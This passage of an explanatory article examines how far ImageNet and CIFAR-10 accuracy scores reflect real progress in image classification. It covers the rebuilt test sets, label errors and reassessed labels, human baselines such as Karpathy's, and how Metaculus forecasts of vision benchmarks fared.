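Every model did worse on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, close to the competition's winning score five years earlier. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 alone, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), in which a broad range of deep networks lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy.

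### Why overfitting is an unlikely cause

If years of repeated testing had inflated the scores, the latest models should have suffered most, since their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. A gain of one point on the old pictures would then bring less than one point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite when they fitted a straight line to each benchmark:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

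ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

One extra point on the old ImageNet pictures went with 1.11 points on the new ones (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19).

It is tempting to conclude that later models also coped better with unfamiliar pictures, but a slope above 1 can arise without that. The researchers offer a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty and each network a skill, *s*. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then

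accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied. Then *z*, the number inside Φ, falls by the same amount for every network.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this well. When the accuracies in the table are converted back into *z*, all four models fall by between 0.44 and 0.47. Subtracting 0.45 from each model's original *z* turns 88.5% into 77.3% and 98.4% into 95.5%, almost exactly the measured scores. The drop shrinks from 11 points to 3 mainly because a model that is nearly always right has few borderline pictures that it could start getting wrong. On ImageNet, *z* falls by 0.31 for AlexNet, 0.34 for ResNet-152 and 0.36 for PNASNet. The slightly larger falls for the more accurate models could reflect a little overfitting, but new pictures with a wider spread of difficulty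 would also produce them.

As with fitting trends, the choice of scale affects whether progress looks larger on the old images or the new ones. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 points on the new ones, but the error rate fell by 61% on the old images and only 50% on the new ones. The ranking of the models doesn't depend on the scale, so it is stronger evidence against serious overfitting than the size of the gains.

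The experiment can't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's original score equally. Every model would then score lower on the new images, and the ranking would stay the same. To detect this, researchers would need images set aside at random when the original test was made, and Recht and colleagues knew of no such set for either benchmark.

They suggest two reasons why repeated testing did so little harm. Researchers mostly build on results that beat the record, so they learn much less about the test images than the number of tests implies. The networks they try are also fairly similar, so they have few chances to find one that does well on the test set by luck but badly on other images.

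### How the choice of photographs moves the score

If overfitting wasn't the main cause, the new pictures must have been harder. The team showed how easily this can happen by making two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs.

| How the team chose pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old validation pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
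| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. This gap is as large as the whole spread in accuracy among the convolutional networks after AlexNet that the team tested. An accuracy figure such as 83% therefore means little without a description of how the photographs were chosen. Pictures that are harder for networks are not necessarily harder for people, who did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 pictures as on the old ones.

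The drop on the matched set is puzzling, because the set's average selection frequency of 0.73 is slightly higher than the original pictures' 0.71. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) reports that a later study by Engstrom and colleagues traced the drop to a statistical bias that the replication had introduced by accident. Such a bias can arise because ten votes measure a picture's clarity only roughly. Some pictures from an unfiltered search get eight votes by luck. Luck is less likely to explain eight votes for an original picture, which had already passed an earlier vote. Matching on votes would then produce a set that is harder than its selection frequency suggests.

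Other ways of collecting pictures also lower scores. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) recreated ImageNet by searching only the captions in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. Networks trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on this version. ImageNet's annotators looked at each picture before accepting it. The researchers argue that this favoured stereotypical views of each object, while a caption search lets in more unusual ones.

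### The same models on a deliberately different dataset

The rebuilt tests still used ImageNet's categories, and the models had been trained on ImageNet's pictures. So these tests can't show whether the same models would have performed best if the field had spent the decade on another dataset. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset to test this.

ImageNot has 1,000 categories, such as "cleats" and "batter", with 1,000 training pictures each. None of the categories are in ImageNet. The researchers chose pictures from LAION by using a language model to find captions that closely matched a category's dictionary definition, and no person checked the labels. The language model had never processed images, so the selection couldn't favour pictures that looked like ImageNet's. The two datasets differ enough that a network could tell which one a picture came from 97% of the time.

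The researchers then trained nine well-known designs from scratch, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt. They gave every design the same tuning budget and fixed the rules in advance, because someone who knows the expected ranking could easily keep adjusting a disappointing network until it matched. They allowed a wider search for settings only when a design failed to train at all.

All nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% for AlexNet to 60% for EfficientNetV2, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided each accuracy by AlexNet's, the relative accuracies on the two datasets lay close to a line with a slope of 1.01.

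The relative gains match less well when measured as reductions in error. From AlexNet to EfficientNetV2, errors fell by about 65% on ImageNet but by only a third on ImageNot. Many of ImageNot's automatic labels are wrong, which limits how far the error can fall, so the smaller reduction may be weak evidence about the networks. The networks also rank in the same order on both datasets, which is harder to dismiss.

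The experiment shows that the nine designs would also have succeeded on ImageNot. However, all nine had already succeeded on ImageNet, so it can't show whether researchers discarded ideas that did badly on ImageNet but would have done well on other images. For forecasters, it is good evidence that progress on ImageNet wasn't peculiar to that benchmark, but weaker evidence that a different benchmark would have led to the same inventions.

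### How many labels are wrong

Testing models on new images shows whether their accuracy extends beyond the original test set, but not whether that set's labels are correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten popular datasets for wrong labels without checking every item by hand. They used a trained network's confidence in each category to flag doubtful labels, then showed each flagged item to five Mechanical Turk workers. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

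| Test set | Pictures | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

These figures are minimums, because the workers saw only flagged pictures. For ImageNet, the researchers also had experts study a sample of the unflagged pictures for about a minute each, and the experts found problems with 16% of them. Since 89% of the validation pictures were not flagged, this adds about 14 percentage points and brings the total to roughly 20%.

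The 20% of labels counted as errors have several different problems. By the experts' percentages, about half are on pictures that show both the labeled object and another from the list. Plainly wrong labels probably make up a little under a tenth of the validation set. A forecaster who took the 20% figure to mean that accuracy could not exceed 80% would be wrong, since the best published score is about 91%.

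### What a few bad labels do to a score

If 5% of the labels in a 50,000-image test set are wrong, a model that identifies every image correctly will be marked wrong on 2,500 of them and score 95%. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels.

Models can learn to do this, because the same annotation process produced the training labels and the same kinds of mistake recur there. Compare an older network, A, with a better one, B:

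| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 47,500 correctly labelled pictures | 43,700 (92%) | 44,650 (94%) |
| Wrong labels repeated on the other 2,500 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Total marked correct | 44,700 | 44,700 |
| Published score | 89.4% | 89.4% |

Model B makes a quarter fewer mistakes than model A on the correctly labelled images and rarely copies the annotators' errors, but the leaderboard shows no progress from A to B.

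The practical ceiling therefore depends on how predictable the labelling mistakes are and how well models learn to imitate them, so it isn't fixed and can't be found by counting bad labels. This is another reason forecasters who fit S-curves to ImageNet records have trouble choosing where the curve should flatten.

Northcutt and colleagues looked for this kind of imitation in 34 ImageNet models. Removing the bad labels hardly changed the overall ranking. But when they ranked the models only on the mislabelled pictures for which the workers had agreed on a better answer, correcting the labels moved NASNet from first place to 29th and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, from last place to first.

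The reversal may exaggerate the problem. The team used a ResNet-50 to flag doubtful labels and propose replacements, so this group contains only images for which people preferred the ResNet's answer. That probably gave other ResNets an advantage on these images, and ResNet-50 itself came second.

### Scores on reassessed labels

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set, allowing several labels for each picture. They collected possible labels from the predictions of six varied models and kept the original label if all six agreed with it. They showed each of the remaining 24,889 pictures to five annotators, with up to eight possible labels at a time. They then combined the answers with a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable annotators. After discarding 3,163 pictures left with no label, they had 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. A model's "ReaL" (reassessed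 labels) accuracy is the share of these pictures for which its first guess is among the accepted labels.

| Model | Original labels | Reassessed labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36% | 62.88% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.24% | 84.79% |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram pictures | 82.65% | 88.19% |
| Assemble ResNet-50 | 82.76% | 87.82% |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| Noisy Student | 88.38% | 90.55% |
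| *The original labels themselves* | *100%* | *90.02%* |

In the weaker half of the models, a one-point gain on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 in the stronger half. Error reductions show the same slowdown. From AlexNet to ResNet-152, errors fell by 50% on the original labels and 59% on the new ones. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, they fell by 47% on the original labels and 38% on the new ones.

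The table includes real examples of the problem described with networks A and B. Assemble ResNet-50 beats the Instagram-trained ResNeXt by 0.11 points on the original labels but loses by 0.37 on the reassessed ones. Noisy Student's 0.83-point lead over BiT-L, which was enough for a new record in January 2020, shrinks to 0.01 points, or about five images, on the reassessed labels.

These two comparisons aren't quite fair, though. BiT-L and the Instagram-trained ResNeXt were among the six models that supplied possible labels, but the models they were compared with weren't. If Noisy Student gave a correct answer that none of the six had suggested, the annotators never saw it, and it counts as wrong under the new labels. In a check against experts, the six models' suggestions covered 97% of the right labels, so the effect should be small, but the differences between the compared models are also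 small.

Beyer and colleagues also found direct evidence that models had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's annotators tended to record. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. On pictures labelled "desktop computer", a model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the recorded one about 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time, a difference that the ability to recognise computers does not explain.

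### The mistakes that remain

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined one by one the mistakes that leading models still made. They began with a vision transformer that scored 89.5% on the original labels. It scored 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes, on about 20,000 images for which an earlier team had recorded several acceptable answers.

Five of the researchers reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes and debated the ones they disagreed on. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that they matched the car's model and number plate design. They decided that 298 of the answers were correct, were too unclear to count as mistakes, or had been marked against a faulty label. That left 378 mistakes and raised the score to 97.9%.

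The panel called about 41% of the remaining mistakes "major", meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong, as when the model labeled a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. In most of the others, the model confused similar things, such as two breeds of white dog.

A second model, a model soup that scored 90.9% on the original labels, made 249 mistakes after the same kind of review. It made about 13% fewer errors than the transformer on the original labels and 34% fewer on the reviewed labels. The two comparisons cover different numbers of pictures, but the gap suggests that bad labels were hiding much of the improvement.

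The panel checked only answers that had been counted as mistakes. If a model's answer matched a wrong label, the panel didn't review it, so the review could raise a model's score but not lower it. Most of the reviewers worked at Google, which had built the transformer. Their verdicts on individual pictures are public, so other researchers can check them.

Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong models had made a major mistake, to see whether models were still improving on such mistakes. Most networks from AlexNet to the ResNets got between 10 and 25 of them right. CoCa, which had beaten the previous record on the full benchmark by only a few hundredths of a point, got 42. With so few pictures, the figures are rough, but they show improvement that barely appeared in the full benchmark score.

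Panels like this are too slow for regular use. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that sorts a model's mistakes into groups like the panel's and ran it on 962 models. The program first removes answers that are right under overlapping categories or additional labels. It then checks whether the model confused two similar things, using 161 groups of categories that an untrained person might mix up. Next it looks for objects outside ImageNet's list, unusual examples of a category, and objects that often appear together, such as a desk and a computer. It counts the remaining mistakes as severe failures.

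More accurate models had a smaller share of severe failures among their mistakes. Among models with the same accuracy, those trained on more data also made fewer severe failures. Peychev and colleagues conclude that top-1 accuracy understates how good the best models are but is still useful for ranking models. Their program assigns each mistake the mildest explanation that fits, so it probably undercounts severe failures. This matters less for comparing models, because the same rule applies to all of them.

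### When a gain counts as progress

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) ask what must be true for a better ImageNet score to count as progress in image classification. They borrow their method from psychology, where researchers have long had to justify drawing conclusions about intelligence from test scores. The argument from a better score to progress needs three steps, each with its own conditions.

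| Step | Conditions |
|---|---|
| From the test pictures to similar pictures | The models are independent of the test pictures; the pictures are independent draws from one source; there are enough of them |
| From ImageNet to other image benchmarks | Results hold up with other categories and sources of pictures; the scoring rule agrees with other reasonable rules |
| From benchmarks to image classification in general | The task captures what people mean by classifying images; the pictures represent their categories; the scoring rule rewards success |

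ImageNet meets the conditions for the first step fairly well, because it has many images and the rebuilt test showed little sign of harm from years of reuse. The models aren't fully independent of the validation set, since Vasudevan and colleagues found exact copies of 797 validation images in the training set. Every copy had a different label from its validation counterpart, so memorising it would have hurt a model's score. Removing the copies changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points.

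The second step fails for claims about the level of accuracy, because scores change so much with the choice of images. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that it succeeds for claims about rankings, which stay nearly the same across datasets and scoring rules.

The third step depends more on judgement than on measurement. ImageNet's wide range of categories supports it, while the many dog breeds and the single label per photograph weaken it. The top-5 rule can also reward odd answers. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" is marked correct, but one that names two other kinds of schnauzer, along with a mailbox and a street sign that are in the picture, is marked wrong.

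Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet scores as evidence that one model classifies images better than another, but not as a measure of either model's accuracy outside ImageNet. Forecasters can treat predicted scores the same way. A correct forecast of 90% on ImageNet is good reason to expect better models than those that score 80%, but little reason to expect 90% accuracy on new photographs.

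Even the ranking is unreliable when models' scores are close. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the model that ranked fourth on the old images came first, and the old leader came third. Their scores differed by 0.4 points on the old images and were the same to one decimal place on the new ones. Six of the nine ImageNet records set between 2019 and 2022 beat the previous record by less than half a point.

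## Human performance on the same images, and how fast machines passed it

The usual account is that machines passed people on ImageNet in 2015. That date rests mainly on the results of one person, the computer vision researcher Andrej Karpathy, who labeled 1,500 of the test photographs in 2014. Other reasonable choices of person, scoring rule and photographs give dates from 2011 to 2022 or later.

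### A forecast from 400 small pictures

Karpathy first tested himself on CIFAR-10 in April 2011. He wrote a program that showed him one test picture at a time and recorded which of the ten classes he chose. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, he reports getting about 94% right on 400 pictures and attributes his errors to pictures that were "really unfair". The best classifier at the time scored about 80%, so its error rate was more than three times his.

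He guessed that it would be hard for programs to get above 80%, and that improvements might take them to between 85% and 90%. His main reason was that 50,000 training examples were too few to cover everything in the test, which he concluded after looking up the most similar training picture for various test pictures. The bird class alone contained large and small species in many poses and at many distances, sometimes with only part of the bird in view.

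By 2015 the best programs had reached 95% accuracy, and Karpathy added a note to his post that the prediction was "way off". He had predicted that programs would remove at most half of the errors, but they had removed about three-quarters, with a training set that still had 50,000 pictures. Having no close match in the training set is a serious problem for a program that compares whole pictures, but probably a smaller one for a network that can learn about beaks from one picture and wings from another.

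Karpathy had said that the range depended on how wrong he was about the shortage of data, so he had at least identified the assumption that failed. He also made too little use of his own score. It showed that the pictures contained enough information for 94% accuracy, though not that a program would learn to use that information from 50,000 examples, since Karpathy had a lifetime of experience seeing things like birds and trucks.

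A score on 400 pictures is uncertain by about 1.2 points, but a much larger test gave almost the same result. Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, had 60 students classify 1,000 pictures each, so six students classified each picture in the test set. The students averaged 93.9%, while the three best networks in the comparison scored between 95.3% and 97.0%. The networks still misclassified some pictures that the students found extremely easy.

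### One person against GoogLeNet

Three years later Karpathy was working in the Stanford laboratory that organised the ImageNet competition, and he wanted to know how impressive GoogLeNet's 6.7% top-5 error was. Karpathy (2014) explains in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* that people don't automatically score 100%, even though people made the labels, because the labellers answered yes or no about a single category, while a contestant has to pick from 1,000.

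His labelling page showed a test photograph next to the full list of categories, with 13 example pictures for each. It grouped related categories and let the user search by name and choose up to five. The task was so difficult that he gave up on hiring online workers or students. His labmates, who knew the dataset, still had error rates of 13% to 15%, even with a version that used GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list to about 100 categories.

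Karpathy trained himself on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute. He made 76 top-5 errors (5.1%), while GoogLeNet made 102 (6.8%) on the same images. If the two were equally accurate, he would get a lead this large by chance about one time in 45.

A second person practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same 258. Nearly half of this person's mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

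Karpathy and GoogLeNet made quite different mistakes:

| Cause of the mistake | GoogLeNet (102 mistakes) | Karpathy (76 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Several listed objects in one photograph | 24 | 12 |
| Very small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Filter that changed the colours or contrast | 13 | 0 |
| Painting, toy, statue or other abstract version | 6 | 0 |
| Similar breeds or species | 7 | 28 |
| Unaware that the category was on the list | – | 18 |
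| Too few example pictures of the category | – | 4 |

The remaining mistakes had other causes, such as wrong labels and unusual viewpoints. Many of Karpathy's errors had little to do with eyesight. Without the 22 in the last two rows, his error rate would have been 3.6%, and without the errors on breeds and species as well, it would have been 1.7%. In February 2015 he similarly estimated that a team of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit. "Human accuracy is not a point," he wrote, because people can make fewer errors with more effort.

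### The announcement of February 2015

Five months after Karpathy published his figure, a Microsoft team reported beating it with a top-5 error of 4.94%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) described the result as the first published case of a program surpassing people on this challenge.

The networks' error of 4.94% was only 0.16 points lower than one person's error of 5.1%, which was measured on 1,500 images and is uncertain by about 0.6 points. The 4.94% also came from six networks combined. The team's best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation images, which was higher than the person's.

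People can combine their answers, as an ensemble of networks does. Karpathy and the second person both labelled 204 of the images, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet got 4.9% of the same images wrong. The 2.4% understates the error the pair would make together, since it allows them ten guesses and assumes that somebody knows which of them to believe. Still, comparing an ensemble with one person is uneven. ResNet's 3.57% error that December was far enough below Karpathy's 5.1% to show that it outperformed him, but not that it would outperform a team of experts.

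He and colleagues wrote that their result does not mean machines recognise objects better than people in general, and that programs still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Their network was right on every test image in 113 categories, but it failed on 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. Part of its advantage came from telling apart breeds and species that most people have no reason to learn.

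### How long the crossing took

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates how long machines took to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. The untrained level comes from five people who tried Karpathy's labelling page and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The trained level is Karpathy's own result.

By this measure, image classifiers took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained human, which AlexNet passed in 2012. They reached the level of a trained human three years later, in 2015, and kept improving for at least five more years.

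The 14-year figure depends on the starting point. AI Impacts counts from 1998, the year of LeNet, an early convolutional network that read handwritten characters, but says it doesn't know when the first successful image classifier appeared. Counting from the first ImageNet competition would give two years. The three-year figure is based on very few people. The untrained level comes from five AI Impacts staff and friends, who worked without a time limit, and the trained level comes from one man.

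Comparing each available human result with the competition winners shows how much the choice of person matters:

| Human result | Top-5 error | First winner with a lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the five untrained people | 26% | 2011 (25.8%) |
| Median of the five | 19% | 2012 (16.4%) |
| Karpathy's labmates | 13–15% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Second trained person | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Strongest of the five untrained people | 11% | 2014 (6.66%) |
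| Karpathy | 5.1% | 2015 (3.57%) |
| Karpathy's estimate for a team of experts | 3% | 2016 (2.99%) |
| His optimistic limit | 2% | none by 2017 (2.25%) |

Machines passed the weakest untrained person three years before they passed the strongest, so they took one to four years to go from untrained to trained human performance, depending on which untrained person is the baseline. The strongest untrained person did slightly better than the second trained one, but they worked on different images and the difference could easily be due to chance.

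### Five trained people and a stricter test

All these comparisons use top-5 error, which is a strange way to test a person. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so anyone who recognizes a turtle can list all five and be marked correct without telling them apart.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues allowed one guess per image but accepted any correct label. Three of the researchers first checked 182,597 different predictions that 72 models had made on about 40,000 images. Five of the researchers then trained for the task, with special exercises on dogs, monkeys and insects. They wrote a guide to 431 categories and consulted an experienced dog-show judge on the hardest cases.

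Each of the five then labelled 2,000 images, half from the original validation set and half from Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set. They could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per category, and the work took a median of 36 hours. The best model in the comparison had trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

| | Original images | Rebuilt test | Original, objects only | Rebuilt, objects only |
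|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

On the original images, the best model was more accurate than two of the five people. On the rebuilt test it was less accurate than all five, because its accuracy fell by 5.9 points while no person's fell by more than 0.9.

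The model was also less accurate than all five people on the 590 object categories. Only ten images were mislabeled by all five people, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Of the 27 images that all 72 models mislabeled, 19 had an object as their main label.

Shankar and colleagues calculate that the five people they tested were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman performance appeared. By their scoring, machines reached the level of a typical trained person around 2020, five years later than the date usually given.

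This human baseline also has weaknesses. All five participants were co-authors of the study, which helps explain their effort, and three had already seen the test images while checking the models' predictions, though they stayed away from the data for six months before their own training. Persons D and E had not seen the images before, and both scored above the best model, though D's lead on the original images was only 0.2 points.

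Models have improved since. With these more generous labels, the vision transformer that Vasudevan and colleagues examined in 2022 ranks between persons C and E. After the panel reviewed its mistakes, it ranks above all five people, though its 98.0% on objects still beats only person A. These comparisons are rough, because the model's score covers many more images and the panel didn't give the people's mistakes the same review.

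### Forecasting "human level by year X"

Suppose someone had predicted in 2010 that machines would reach human level on ImageNet by 2015. The forecast would have been exactly right if human level meant Karpathy's performance, three years too late if it meant the median untrained person's, and about five years too early under the stricter scoring. Someone judging the forecast afterwards could choose the baseline that gave the verdict they wanted.

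Parikh and Zitnick (2010) compared people with programs on several recognition tasks and found that programs were already close to people on contrived image collections but far behind on more realistic ones, such as photographs of indoor scenes. Depending on the images, a forecaster in 2010 could have cited data showing that machines were almost at human level or far below it.

The people in Shankar's study spent up to 40 minutes on a single image. But all five still beat the best model on the images that typically took them a minute or less, about three-quarters of the total. Each scored at least 97.5% on these, while the best model scored 96.2% on the original images and 92.3% on the rebuilt ones. Even at a minute per image, though, hiring people to sort a million photographs costs more than running a network, so a company might prefer the network long before the network is more accurate.

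Nobody in 2010 could have looked up the trained human score, since Karpathy didn't measure it until 2014. A forecast of "top-5 error below 5% on the competition's test images, without extra training data, by the end of 2015" would have avoided this problem, because anyone could have checked it against ResNet's result. A forecast of when machines will match people should also specify how many people are tested, how much training and time they get, how many guesses they have, and who chooses the images.

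## Scored forecasts: what people predicted for vision benchmarks and what happened

In December 2020, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus began competing to predict scores on ImageNet and other vision benchmarks. Their median forecast was too low on both ImageNet questions with a short deadline, by 0.25 points for June 2021 and by 1.4 points for January 2022. On some other benchmarks, they overestimated progress. Similar contests have since covered robust accuracy, mathematics and programming, with equally mixed results.

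### How a forecast earns a score

Karpathy's 2011 forecast for CIFAR-10 gave a range but no probability, so we can't measure exactly how much the result should have surprised him. A probabilistic forecast spreads a total probability of 100% over the possible results. On Metaculus, each forecaster draws a curve over a range of scores, highest where they think the result is most likely to fall, and the site combines the curves into one.

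The median of the combined curve is the score that the result is equally likely to land above or below. The middle half runs from the lower quartile to the upper quartile, with a 25% chance of a result on each side. A single result outside the middle half doesn't show that a forecast was bad, because half of all results should land there. Forecasters are well calibrated if, over many questions, about a quarter of the results land above the upper quartile and about 80% land inside their 80% intervals.

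Someone could be well calibrated with intervals too wide to be useful. The log score also rewards precision:

log score = log₂(*f*(*x*) / *u*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the height of the forecaster's curve at the actual result *x*, and *u* is the height of a flat curve that treats every result in the range as equally likely. Suppose the range runs from 86% to 90%, which gives the flat curve a height of 0.25 per point. A forecaster whose curve has a height of 1 at the result scores log₂ 4 = 2, while one whose curve has a height of 1/16 there scores −2. A score of zero means the forecast did no better than the flat curve. Some sites use a different logarithm base, which changes only the units.

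Forecasters get the best expected log score by reporting what they believe. Take a forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance that a record will stand until the deadline and a 30% chance that it will fall. Compared with an even split between the two outcomes, reporting 70% has an expected score of

0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.12.

Reporting 90% instead gives an expected score of about −0.10, because the loss if the record is broken outweighs the extra gain if it stands. When the deadline is a few months away, "no change" is often the most likely single outcome, so forecasters can easily assign it too high a probability.

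### The two ImageNet questions

Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be at* (2020) asked for the record top-1 accuracy on 14 June 2021. The question closed four months earlier, on 13 February. The combined forecast of its 74 participants had a median of 86.57% and an interquartile range of 86.46% to 87.05%. The result was 86.78%.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned the tournament, later published an analysis of it, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). The analysis used a second forecast, which Metaculus calculates from the same predictions by a proprietary method. Its median, 86.53%, differed from the first forecast's by only 0.04 points, but its middle half was much narrower, from 86.46% to 86.64%. The result therefore fell inside the middle half of the first forecast but above that of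 the second.

The question's title doesn't mention extra data, but the result of 86.78% shows that Metaculus excluded models trained with it. Meta Pseudo Labels had reached 90.2% with outside images five months before the deadline, so 86.78% can't have been the overall record. It exactly matches the score that an NFNet trained only on ImageNet reached in May 2021. The same reasoning applies to the January 2022 question, which resolved at 88.3% when the overall record was above 90%. A forecaster who read only the title and looked up the highest published score would have been several points too high on both questions.

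The first forecast missed because forecasters were in effect predicting that a new record would last four months. On 11 February 2021, two days before the question closed, a paper reported 86.5% for an earlier NFNet, and the final median forecast was only 0.03 points higher. In May, researchers trained a network from the same family on batches that contained 16 differently altered copies of each picture, and it gained just under 0.3 points.

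Forecasters put a quarter of the probability on scores below 86.46%, even though a record score can't go down. Rounding may explain part of this, since the paper gave its score to one decimal place. Some forecasters also probably hadn't returned to the site since the paper appeared.

The miss was only 125 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the forecast still had a positive log score of 0.78. Metaculus also gives the participants' combined forecast a positive "baseline score", which means it did better than a flat curve.

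The forecast for January 2022 did worse. Its median was 86.91%, its middle half ran from 86.53% to 87.58%, and it gave only about an 8% chance to a result at least as high as the actual 88.3%. The median was too low by 1.4 points, or roughly 700 images, and the log score was −1.14, lower than a flat curve would have scored.

Two results in November 2021 account for most of this miss. Masked autoencoding reached 87.8%, and a related method called PeCo reached 88.3%. Both hide parts of each training picture and train a vision transformer to fill them in before it learns from any labels. This lets a large transformer learn more from ImageNet's own pictures, so it depends less on outside pictures. Forecasters in early 2021 couldn't have learned of this approach from NFNet's scores, but they could have allowed for some new method in ten months. The upper quartile of 87.58% left room for about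 one more point of progress.

### Few examples and a disputed index

The tournament also included one-shot classification on miniImageNet, in which a program has to recognise new categories after seeing one labelled example of each. Other questions used an Image Classification Performance Index that Metaculus had defined for the tournament. The medians and middle halves below come from the forecast that Prieto analysed, except for December 2024, where the median comes from the participants' combined forecast.

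| Measure | Date | Median | Middle half | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-1, % | June 2021 | 86.53 | 86.46–86.64 | 86.78 |
| ImageNet top-1, % | January 2022 | 86.91 | 86.53–87.58 | 88.3 |
| miniImageNet, % | June 2021 | 82.97 | 82.94–83.77 | 84.81 |
| miniImageNet, % | January 2022 | 83.71 | 82.95–85.31 | 84.81 |
| miniImageNet, % | February 2023 | 89.93 | 87.06–91.01 | 86.11 |
| miniImageNet, % | December 2024 | 88.1 | – | 86.11 |
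| Index | June 2021 | 115.47 | 115.08–117.09 | 118.29 or 120.87 |
| Index | January 2022 | 123.46 | 120.49–126.66 | 121.13 or 123.71 |
| Index | February 2023 | 130.87 | 125.71–136.61 | 128.94 |

On miniImageNet, forecasts were too low for the first date and much too high for February 2023. The record was 84.81% in June 2021. Reaching the median forecast for February 2023 required removing about a third of the remaining errors in 20 months, but researchers removed about 9%. The record was still 86.11% in December 2024, the same as in February 2023, according to Metaculus' page for the later date. The Metaculus estimate for December 2026, which covers only models trained without extra data, is nevertheless 90.5%.

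The index's first two results differ between sources. For June 2021, Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020) gives 118.29 and Prieto's data give 120.87. For January 2022, the figures are 121.13 and 123.71. The gap is 2.58 both times and disappears by February 2023. A correction to one of the index's components could produce a constant gap, but neither source explains it.

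The discrepancy matters little for June 2021, because both values are above the middle half. For January 2022, the median was either almost exactly right or more than two points too high, depending on which value is used.

The index forecast for December 2026 looks doubtful on either set of values. Metaculus shows a median of 204, with the middle half of the distribution between 176 and 247. The index rose by between five and eight points from January 2022 to February 2023, when it reached 128.94. If it kept rising at the faster of those rates, it would reach about 157 in December 2026. Forecasters also gave a 3.3% chance to a value below 120, which the index had passed long before the question closed in February 2025. If the index is built from record scores, it can't fall, so some forecasts in the combined curve were probably years out of date.

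### All 69 questions together

By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear results. Prieto calculated the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell, reversing the scale for measures on which a lower number means faster progress. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly. Across all 69 questions, the departure from an even spread was not statistically significant.

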